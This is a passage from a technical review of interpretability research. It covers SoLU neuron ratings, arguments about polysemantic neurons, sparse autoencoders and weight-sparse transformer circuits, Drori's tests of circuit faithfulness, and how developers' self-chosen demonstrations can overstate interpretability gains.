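The comparison may be confounded, because SoLU models may simply be easier to connect. Connecting two copies of the same SoLU model worked better than connecting two copies of the same GeLU model, and an easier later half could explain some of the difference between the two directions. Brown and colleagues point out that both mixed combinations did worse than two identical GeLU models, so ease of connection cannot account for all the damage. This does not explain why one mixed direction did worse than the other.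 The largest model had 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues did not examine in this experiment whether individual neurons had clear meanings.

Other researchers have relied on the original finding without retesting it. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) presents an automatic method for describing neurons and tests it on a six-layer SoLU model, on the grounds that such models have more neurons with a single feature. This makes sense for a first trial, but the results may not carry over to ordinary models. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) adapts SoLU with LayerNorm to small image networks to reduce interference between features.

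In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still credit SoLU with making more neurons monosemantic, and name the smuggling of features through LayerNorm as its main limitation. They conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the network's incentive to compress features, and see this as a reason to constrain the whole network instead. They are right about the limitation but give SoLU too much credit, because the raters judged only whether one rule explained most of a neuron's strongest activations. A neuron can pass that test while responding weakly to many other things.

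## Why strong activations overstate how clear a neuron is

After publishing the SoLU paper, Elhage and colleagues added a note about their neuron ratings, which were based only on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Such passages can show whether a neuron has a single meaning when it is strongly active, but not what it responds to the rest of the time. The team had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall. After further experiments, they doubted this, particularly for models designed to have clear strong activations. They now consider the measure a poor guide for building models with monosemantic neurons, though it may still reveal the feature a neuron represents most strongly.

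### A "music neuron" that mostly responds to other things

Suppose a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens in a large collection of text. Of these, 1,000 are in phrases about music, and the rest are in legal text, dates and computer code.

| Activation strength | Music tokens | Other tokens | Share about music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 to 8 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 to 6 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
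| 2 to 4 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 0 to 2 | 500 | 8,150 | 6% |

A rater who sees the 20 strongest examples finds music in every one, but music makes up only 10% of the tokens that activate the neuron. It may be fairer to weight each token by its activation strength, since strong activations usually affect the model's output more. If each token's strength is taken as the midpoint of its range, music accounts for about 22% of the total activation.

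An architecture can make such a neuron look clearer without changing what it responds to. Suppose that in an ordinary model, 40 of the legal tokens also activated the neuron at strengths of 8 to 10. Only about 56% of the strongest examples would be about music, and the neuron would fail the 80% test that the SoLU raters used. If a new activation function lowers those 40 activations below 4, the neuron passes, although it still responds to the same 10,000 tokens. SoLU does shrink weaker activations relative to stronger ones, and the LayerNorm that follows can enlarge them again.

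### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The choice of text can mislead a rater too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a team at Google ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an older language model, and recorded the 768 values that its final layer produces for each sentence. They called each value a neuron and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most strongly.

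The questions from the website Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have had a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron does.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top or random sentences. For comparison, the team included the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 values.

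| Ten sentences shown | Sets rated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections, but the sample was small. Only five of the 25 neuron sets came from Quora, so it seems that at most five neurons were rated on all four collections.

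Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar values, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space of possible values. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to be neighbors and to share a topic, even if the direction has no meaning. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, reporting between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set.

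Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The team checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, usually in the same direction each time, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The comparison with random directions does not apply to SoLU. No activation function acts separately on each of BERT's 768 final values, so there was little reason to expect those values to be clearer than random mixtures. The SoLU raters also rejected about 65% of ordinary neurons, so they did not see patterns everywhere. But the main recommendation, to test an interpretation on several kinds of text, applies to any neuron.

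Automatic ratings can have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier model. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they covered most of a neuron's strongest activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 of the top-scoring explanations. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases where their explanations implied they should be, and the explanations covered only half of the cases where the neurons were active.

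GPT-4's score used five strongly activating passages and five random ones. If a neuron responds only to "2000", the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" would probably still get a perfect score, because "2001" is unlikely to appear in five random passages. Across the 300 explanations, GPT-4's scores had almost no relation to the test results (a correlation of −0.1). Part of the reason may be that all 300 already had high scores.

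### Rating neurons across their whole range

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the weakness they saw in Anthropic's earlier ratings. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the layer's values from a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Their main autoencoder had 4,096 of these units, which they call features.

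One author scored neurons and features without knowing which were which. The team divided the range from zero to each neuron or feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from them. In the made-up example, drawing evenly from the five ranges would give a rater a sample that is about 60% music, compared with 100% among the strongest examples and 10% among all active tokens.

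One author scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The score depended on how confident and specific the interpretation was, whether the examples fitted it, and whether the unit's effect on the next token made sense. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant the author could not form a hypothesis. The median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals.

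Even the features were less clear when weakly active. One responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have further meanings hidden among their weak activations.

The only rater had a stake in the autoencoder, so the exact scores warrant some caution. A separate replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, found that the core results seemed to hold for another small model.

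The 512 neurons used an ordinary activation function, so their low scores don't show how SoLU neurons would score on the same test. No one appears to have published such a test of SoLU neurons. The closest is the SoLU team's own informal check of one neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Brown and colleagues tested SoLU models independently but did not look at what the neurons mean.

Some later accounts claim more than this evidence supports. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) states that SoLU pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and the LayerNorm instead of removing it. Barez and colleagues state as fact that neurons suppressed by SoLU remain polysemantic. Both statements are plausible, but nobody has measured how often either is true.

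### Why a neuron may have several meanings without superposition

Bricken and colleagues also argue that no architecture can make a language model fully monosemantic. They had first expected that one could, though the model would perform much worse, and they were willing to accept that for research. After many attempts, they concluded that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable".

Their argument starts with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and exactly one is present at a time. Each feature determines a different next token. Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token.

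- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty a quarter of the time, at no cost. The rest of the time it has to divide its prediction equally among three tokens, at a cost of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose from. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. Superposition cannot be the cause, because there is only one neuron, so no feature is spread over several.

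More generally, if the neuron is on for a share q of the time, the lowest possible loss is

ln 4 − H(q), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

H(q) is the neuron's entropy, which is largest when the neuron is on half the time. A neuron that is on only for a rare feature passes very little information to the rest of the network, so it becomes more useful if it also responds to other features. Most features of real text, such as Arabic script, are rare, so the pressure to combine them may be even stronger than in the example. A neuron can respond to a single feature if that feature is common enough. If A is present half the time and the others a sixth of the time each, the loss is 0.55 when the neuron is on for A alone and 0.61 when it is also on for B.

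Bricken and colleagues also trained language models in which only one neuron per layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the individual neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. They give no figures, so it is hard to judge how far the models fell short. If exactly one neuron is on, a layer of 512 on-off neurons has only 512 possible states instead of 2⁵¹², so some neurons almost have to cover several features.

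### Testing the assumptions

Whether training favors a neuron with two meanings depends on the loss. Suppose the same one-neuron model minimized squared error, the squared distance between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The loss would be 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 if the neuron were on for A alone, and also 1/2 if it were on for A and B, so training would not favor the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues point out this exception, but language models do not train on squared error.

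Earlier experiments fit this exception. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger trained small networks with squared error to recover 512 artificial features from 64 mixed inputs. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on how they were trained. In the clearest network, 508 of the 512 features had at least one monosemantic neuron, and the other four had one that was nearly monosemantic. Jermyn and Schiefer later co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, so the case against architectural solutions comes partly from people who had worked on them.

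Those networks also had twice as many neurons as features, whereas the four-feature example has too few neurons. With one neuron for A and one for B, the model cannot tell C from D, which leaves a loss of (1/2) ln 2, or about 0.35. If one neuron is on for A and B and the other for A and C, every feature produces a different combination and the loss can fall to zero. With enough neurons, giving each a single meaning does not raise the loss. Three are enough here, because the model can use one each for A, B and C and identify D when none is active.

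Real language models probably do not have enough neurons to represent each feature separately. When Bricken and colleagues trained larger autoencoders on their 512 neurons, they kept finding finer distinctions, such as separate features for "the" in different branches of mathematics. Adding neurons also increases the compute needed to run a model. Jermyn and colleagues tried to limit this increase with simple forms of sparsity, but the loss rose substantially. They also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

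The four-feature example also assumes that only one feature is present at a time. This is roughly true of some features, such as the language of a passage, and one neuron in the one-layer model responded to a mixture of non-English languages. But a sentence can be in German, be about music and contain a date. If features that share a neuron often occur together, the network may have trouble telling them apart.

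The argument is stronger if the neuron isn't limited to being on or off. If it activates at a different strength for each of the four features, the model can distinguish all four and bring its loss close to zero. The neuron then carries information about every feature, but a rater who looked only at its strongest activations would see just one.

The argument gives a good reason why ordinary training will not make every neuron monosemantic, but it doesn't rule out that another architecture or training method could. For example, developers could add a term to the training objective that penalizes mixed meanings, if they found a way to measure them.

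Partial gains are also consistent with the argument, and several teams have reported some. OpenAI found that models trained with other activation functions got better explanation scores. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) reports that CRATE, an architecture with built-in sparsity, made neurons up to 103% more interpretable than those of a similar GPT-2 model. Both results come from the models' developers and rely on automatic measures, and OpenAI's scores mainly reflect strong activations. The CRATE figure is also relative, so it could mean a rise from about 10% to 20% or from about 40% to 80%. In small artificial networks, *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition* found that slight changes to the activation function greatly changed the amount of superposition but barely affected the loss.

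### A stronger baseline from ordinary neurons

Developers have to compare an architecture with an ordinary model to show that it helps, and ordinary neurons may be more useful than many researchers assumed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested seven language models for more than 100 features. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context, although early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons.

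In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many ordinary neurons it takes to account for a particular behavior. They looked for circuits, the small parts of a network that produce its behavior on one task. Their main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". To test a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the value of every unit outside it with that unit's average. A circuit is perfectly faithful if the model then keeps its full preference for the correct verb.

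Earlier studies had found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices. First, the studies used the output of each MLP layer, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons' values. Using the neurons' own values made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the studies ranked the units with a noisy method. With a better method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which made neurons comparable to autoencoder features. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result.

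Arora and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new kind of autoencoder to compare it with neurons. Developers of new architectures should also make this comparison, using the neurons' own values and the better ranking method. Otherwise, their circuits may look small only because the comparison is weak. The ordinary GeLU models in the SoLU study may also be an outdated baseline, because many newer models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two values. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model represent more features while keeping few neurons active, but they did not test this.

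A small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons. A neuron that matters for verb agreement may also respond to unrelated things in other text, and *NeuronScope* (2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected. This is good evidence that the 23 neurons affect the answer, but it gives little information about how clear the other 234 are. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

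## Small readable circuits that may not match the model

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reported a way to get circuits small enough for a person to read in full (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then cut each model down to the part that performs one narrow task. An outside replication mostly confirmed that these circuits are smaller than those of ordinary models, but it also found that a small, readable circuit can work differently from the model it came from.

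### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained only on Python code. After every training step, the training program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It gradually reduced the number of weights it kept over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary dense models of similar ability, so the team does not expect anyone to build frontier models this way.

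Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list.

To find the circuit for a task, the team divided the model into nodes, such as neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes the values that pass between layers. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A pruning procedure then learned which nodes to keep, searching for the fewest that reached a target loss on the task. It fixed every other node at its average value over the training text (mean ablation). The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

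At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted text equally well. The team mainly measures size by the number of edges, which favors sparse models. Ten neurons reading from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but only a handful in a model where most weights are zero. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to read, but part of the reduction follows directly from the limit on nonzero weights.

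Deleting weights from a finished network may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that vision transformers pruned after training had somewhat larger circuits than the dense original.

### The developers' own checks

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and closes strings. Early in the model, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The team worked through this task and two others by hand, choosing all three because their circuits looked simple.

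Each circuit could perform its task with the rest of the model fixed at average values. Deleting the circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact model badly damaged performance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) therefore calls the connections in the quotation-mark circuit both sufficient and necessary.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that these checks fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values the model produced on other text. In early attempts, they found even that part of the test much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They defended mean ablation partly by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt its performance much more often than help it. That argument would work for ablations chosen at random, but the pruning procedure searches for ablations that help.

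The team's best evidence is a prediction about the full model that held up. The bracket circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. When the team gave the unpruned model long nested lists, it began to close them with one bracket instead of two. A stray open bracket in a code comment also caused an error, as the circuit implied. An unfaithful circuit could easily have failed this test. However, dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the result is not specific evidence for this circuit.

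### Drori's replication

Jacob Drori, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, repeated the study with his own code, including his own version of the pruning procedure. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, used two-layer models trained on simple English stories. One was dense, and in the other three the share of nonzero weights was 1 in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500. He extracted circuits for three tasks:

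- In the pronoun task, the model continues a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- In the two-name task, it continues a phrase such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name.
- In the question task, it ends a sentence with a period or a question mark.

On the pronoun and two-name tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by less. The comparison is rough because Drori did not give the models equal numbers of nonzero weights. But he counted nodes instead of edges, which removes the automatic advantage sparse models get from having few connections. The circuits also looked interpretable to him.

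He changed one important step, setting deleted nodes to zero instead of fixing them at their average, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. (A commenter who had run similar experiments generally found the opposite.) His tests of faithfulness therefore apply to circuits found with zero ablation.

### Four tests of faithfulness

Earlier researchers found that masking parts of a vision network can produce good performance even when its weights are random. Drori wondered whether pruning could likewise "find" a circuit that the model does not use. He changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori found the difference somewhat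 reassuring, but worried that so few nodes could perform a task that makes no sense.

Pruning can create a behavior that the full model lacks by removing one of two nodes that cancel each other out. Suppose that after a female name, one node raises the score for "when" by 4 and another lowers it by 4, so together they have no effect. If the procedure deletes only the node that lowers the score, the remaining one becomes a circuit for predicting "when". A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence on its own of how the full model works. A nonsense task is a useful baseline, much as random concepts are for CBMs.

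Drori also compared an attention head in one pronoun circuit before and after pruning. A head assigns a weight to each earlier token and adds up the tokens' values in those proportions. In the full model, this head put most of its weight on the name. Pruning removed every node that computes these weights, so the head weighted all tokens equally. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were large on names and close to zero elsewhere. The pruned circuit therefore doesn't show how the full model picks out the name.

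Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit and the full model. In a circuit for the question task, one node was negative on questions and near zero otherwise, and the circuit used it to lower the score for a question mark. In the full model, the node's value at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. In a two-name circuit, a node tracked the gender of the first name through to the final token, but in the full model its value at that token did not depend on the first name.

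Drori's remaining example is less convincing. A node that was positive on male names in the full model became negative on female names after pruning. His description suggests that the node was near zero for the other gender in each case. If so, its value was still higher for male names after pruning, and only the scale had shifted. These cases show that nodes can change roles, but Drori did not count how often they do.

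In the most telling test, which used the two-name task, Drori pruned with prompts in which the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit can get these prompts right either by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. He then tested the circuits on prompts in which both people had the same gender, where the second rule always gives the wrong answer. The full model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.81 on these prompts, compared with 0.89 on the opposite-gender prompts, so it must have relied mainly on the first name.

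He ran the pruning procedure 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of them followed the wrong rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that behaved quite differently. Part of the problem is that the pruning prompts did not favor one rule over another. More varied prompts would probably have prevented this error, but a researcher usually won't know in advance which rules the prompts can't distinguish.

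### How LayerNorm can help a pruned circuit

Drori suspected that LayerNorm was helping his circuits reach a low loss. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write, so the values that reach the model's last LayerNorm are smaller overall. LayerNorm divides them by their size, which enlarges what is left. It also restored small activations in SoLU models.

Suppose the nodes of the full model together add 10 units in favor of "she", and the whole list of values has a size of 50. Dividing 10 by 50 gives a push toward "she" of 0.2. A pruned circuit might add only 3 units, but if the overall size has dropped to 5, the push becomes 0.6. The circuit then favors "she" more strongly than the full model does, with less than a third of the original signal.

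To prevent this, Drori recorded the divisors from the full model and used them in the pruned one, which made the circuits needed to reach a given loss much larger. On the two-name task, circuits from the wider of two sparse models then generalized better to same-gender prompts, but circuits from the narrower model generalized worse. This surprised Drori, who noted that he had tuned the pruning settings only once per model and task, so they might have been lucky for one model and unlucky for the other. Rescaling is therefore not the only cause of unfaithful circuits.

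OpenAI's circuits could benefit in a similar way, because the models Gao and colleagues trained use a variant of LayerNorm that divides by overall size. After pruning, the team also fitted a scale and a shift to each circuit's outputs, and wrote that it was unclear whether this was principled in general.

### What the tests fault, and proposed fixes

Drori concluded that the pruning method is flawed, and that his results reveal little about whether weight-sparse training is promising. They also do not directly show that OpenAI's published circuits are unfaithful, because OpenAI used larger models and mean ablation. He suspected that mean ablation might have been more faithful in his own models too, but with circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

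However, OpenAI's necessity check does not settle whether a circuit matches the model, because a node can be necessary and still play a different role after pruning. For example, deleting the name signals in Drori's pronoun circuit would presumably hurt the full model as well, even though the circuit leaves out how the model finds the name.

Drori recommended that researchers stop judging circuits only by size and loss, develop a good measure of faithfulness, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. He tried one faithfulness measure, the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that a circuit contains, and all the circuits he examined scored poorly. He gave this result little weight because many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep the model's values in their normal range.

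A commenter who works on splitting models' weights into components proposed a tougher form of pruning. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an adversary then chooses which of the others to delete, trying to maximize the loss. In the earlier example with "when", the adversary would leave in the node that lowers the score, and the false circuit would fail. The commenter said this also removes the need to freeze LayerNorm. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of text, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used adversarial ablations of this kind to split up the weights of an ordinary 67-million-parameter language model. Another commenter suggested testing models trained without LayerNorm.

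Even with a better ablation, researchers would still have other choices to make. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse models to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared a circuit from a dense model with one from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits shared most of their attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. The tie-breaking method, which papers may not report, can therefore affect whether two models seem to use the same circuit.

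### Testing one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) provides evidence in favor of sparse training without pruning to a small circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters, across the whole range of text a model was trained on. They proposed no architecture of their own, and studied OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

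For each nonzero weight they sampled, they set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short piece of code that picks out the tokens where the weight should matter. The researchers scored each rule with two quantities:

- Recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns when they restore the weight only at the tokens the rule picks out.
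- Inverse is the share that returns when they restore it only at all the other tokens.

The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and picks out no more than half of all tokens. A rule that picked tokens at random could score only about 0.5. The rule for one weight in OpenAI's model was "the token is *import* or *from*". Restoring the weight at those two words brought back all the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else brought back none.

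The researchers also scored each rule on new text, because a rule might fit only the text it was written from. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight had to pass on average over ten new samples and score clearly above the noise.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
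| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The relative advantage of the sparse models grew as the test became stricter. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal raised the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but left the four models in the same order, so the order is much better established than the percentages.

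The study's headline figures are higher than those from its strictest test. The abstract reports 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. Another version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35%, which matches the single new sample. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count zero weights as explained, so the conclusion would hold without any test in a model with 99% of its weights at zero.

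Some of the researchers' choices may have made the sparse models look worse than they are. The rules could depend only on nearby tokens, so they could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". OpenAI had not released its training data, so the researchers used public Python code instead. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, found that such code usually contains words this model never learned, which made its neurons harder to interpret.

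These results are compatible with Drori's, because removing one weight from an otherwise complete model allows little of the cancellation and rescaling that can help a heavily pruned circuit. The study therefore supports sparse training but doesn't show that the circuits that pruning extracts match the model. It also tests only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation, so even a weight that passes the test is only partly explained.

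## How self-chosen demonstrations overstate the gain

Papers that introduce an interpretable-by-design architecture usually include a demonstration. It might be an X-ray grade that changes after a correction, a neuron whose examples share a theme, or a circuit small enough to draw on one page. Developers then invite readers to accept an argument with four premises:

1. The demonstration is clear, and what it appears to show really happens in the model.
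2. It is typical of the architecture.
3. The measure behind it tracks how well people can understand the model.
4. The baseline, usually an ordinary network, got a fair chance.

If all four premises are true, the architecture has made the model easier to understand. Because this conclusion needs every premise, it is less certain than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be 41%. A false premise would make the demonstration weak evidence of success, but it wouldn't show that the architecture failed. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* similarly advises people who develop data analysis methods that plausible, interesting results are not enough to show that a new method is better than existing ones.

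Each premise depends on choices that developers usually make themselves. The table lists some of these choices, each with a case from earlier tests and a control that would expose the problem.

| Premise | Choice | How it can inflate the result | Case | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Search for the smallest circuit that performs a task | The search can assemble a circuit that the full model does not use | Drori found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a meaningless task | Nonsense tasks |
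| Typical | Present neurons found while exploring | Readers see only the clearest neurons | The base64 neuron of Elhage and colleagues | Neurons drawn at random |
| Typical | Test a circuit on the kind of prompt used to find it | A wrong rule can give the right answers | Many of Drori's two-name circuits failed when both people had the same gender | Unseen inputs of another kind |
| Measure | Rate neurons by their strongest activations | Unrelated weak activations stay out of sight | The SoLU ratings by Elhage and colleagues | Examples from the full activation range |
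| Measure | Report concept accuracy on by-class labels | A model can recognize the species and look up its attributes | In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, CEM scores barely moved when the team blurred the relevant body part | Hiding the evidence for each concept |
| Baseline | Compare a CBM only with guessing or with older CBMs | The image network may supply most of the accuracy | In *VLG-CBM*, random concepts beat a language model's concepts by 15 points on CUB | Random concepts with the same image network |

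When people judge the results, decoys can serve as a control. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) describes a study in which an algorithm picked out genes and gene interactions that might contribute to a heart disease. Cardiovascular biologists reviewed its findings blind, mixed with mid-ranked and random interactions. If reviewers approve the decoys as readily as the algorithm's top choices, their approval is little evidence that the algorithm chose well. The random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed in with BERT's neurons served the same purpose.

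A fair baseline can also be a test of the model's behavior that does not involve looking inside it. *Pando* (2026) scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of a model's behavior on new inputs, compared with methods that do not look inside the model. Without such a baseline, a method can score well by producing plausible explanations that do not help anyone predict what the model will do. Gao and colleagues were able to predict from the bracket circuit that their sparse model would fail on long lists. Testing the model on long lists would have revealed the same failure, although the team knew where to look because of the circuit.

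### Choosing results and optimizing a measure

If developers choose favorable results, the gain should shrink when someone repeats the test on new material. Suppose a team tries ten activation functions, none of which makes neurons more interpretable, and rates 60 neurons from each model. If 35% of the neurons in every model are interpretable, chance will typically move each score by about 6 percentage points, and the best of the ten will score about 44% on average. A team that reports only this model will seem to have gained 9 points. With 60 new neurons from the same model, the score will probably fall back to about 35%. The SoLU result doesn't fit this pattern, because the gain was about 25 points across models of four sizes.

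A gain that comes from optimizing a measure can persist when the test is repeated. If a team adjusts an activation function until it pushes unrelated activations out of the top examples, as with the "music neuron", new neurons from the same model will score just as well. Only a different measure, such as a rating across the full activation range, would reveal the unrelated activations. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize for it.

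Researchers can do this without noticing, as Drori may have done when he chose zero ablation because it made his circuits smaller.

Some measures are unreliable even before anyone optimizes for them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the measures researchers use to score descriptions of neurons. One check adds incorrect concept labels, which should lower the score of any previously correct description. The F1 score passes this check. Correlation fails it when calculated on a mix of strongly activating and random examples, and OpenAI used a similar mix to score its descriptions of GPT-2 neurons.

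Saralajew and colleagues recommend that evaluations of new CBM architectures treat accuracy as supporting evidence, not as the main criterion. They want papers to report how well a probe can predict the label from the concept scores alone, and how well the true concept labels predict the label. Where possible, papers should also report whether the scores respond to the right part of the image. A developer could still optimize for any one of these results, but it would be harder to improve all of them without improving the model.

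Developers can overstate the gain through ordinary work habits, without any dishonesty. For example, if they check their own method for bugs more carefully than a competitor's, the comparison is unfair even if every bug they fix is real. Comparisons therefore need controls even when the developers are honest.

### Whether the field favors weak methods

A reader in a forum discussion of the SoLU paper argued that researchers get citations, funding and jobs for methods that seem to make networks interpretable with little loss of performance. In the reader's view, some methods may seem to do this only because they are too weak to reveal what they miss, and researchers will be rewarded for those as well. The reader adapted a saying from cryptography, that anyone can invent a code they are not clever enough to break themselves.

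This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose researchers try 100 designs, of which 20 make models easier to understand. A weak test passes 90% of the good designs and 50% of the bad ones. The field accepts 18 good designs and 40 bad ones, so only 31% of the accepted designs are good. If a stronger test passes the same 18 good designs but only 5% of the bad ones, 82% of the 22 accepted designs are good.

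The general argument is hard to refute because its supporters can always suppose that a successful method has undiscovered faults. Researchers could test it by building networks with known faults. For example, some networks could do all their computation in the places a method examines, while others did part of it elsewhere. If people using the method could reliably tell the two kinds apart, the method would be strong enough to reveal that fault. *Pando* takes a step toward such a test by training models to give faithful explanations of their behavior, unfaithful ones, or none.

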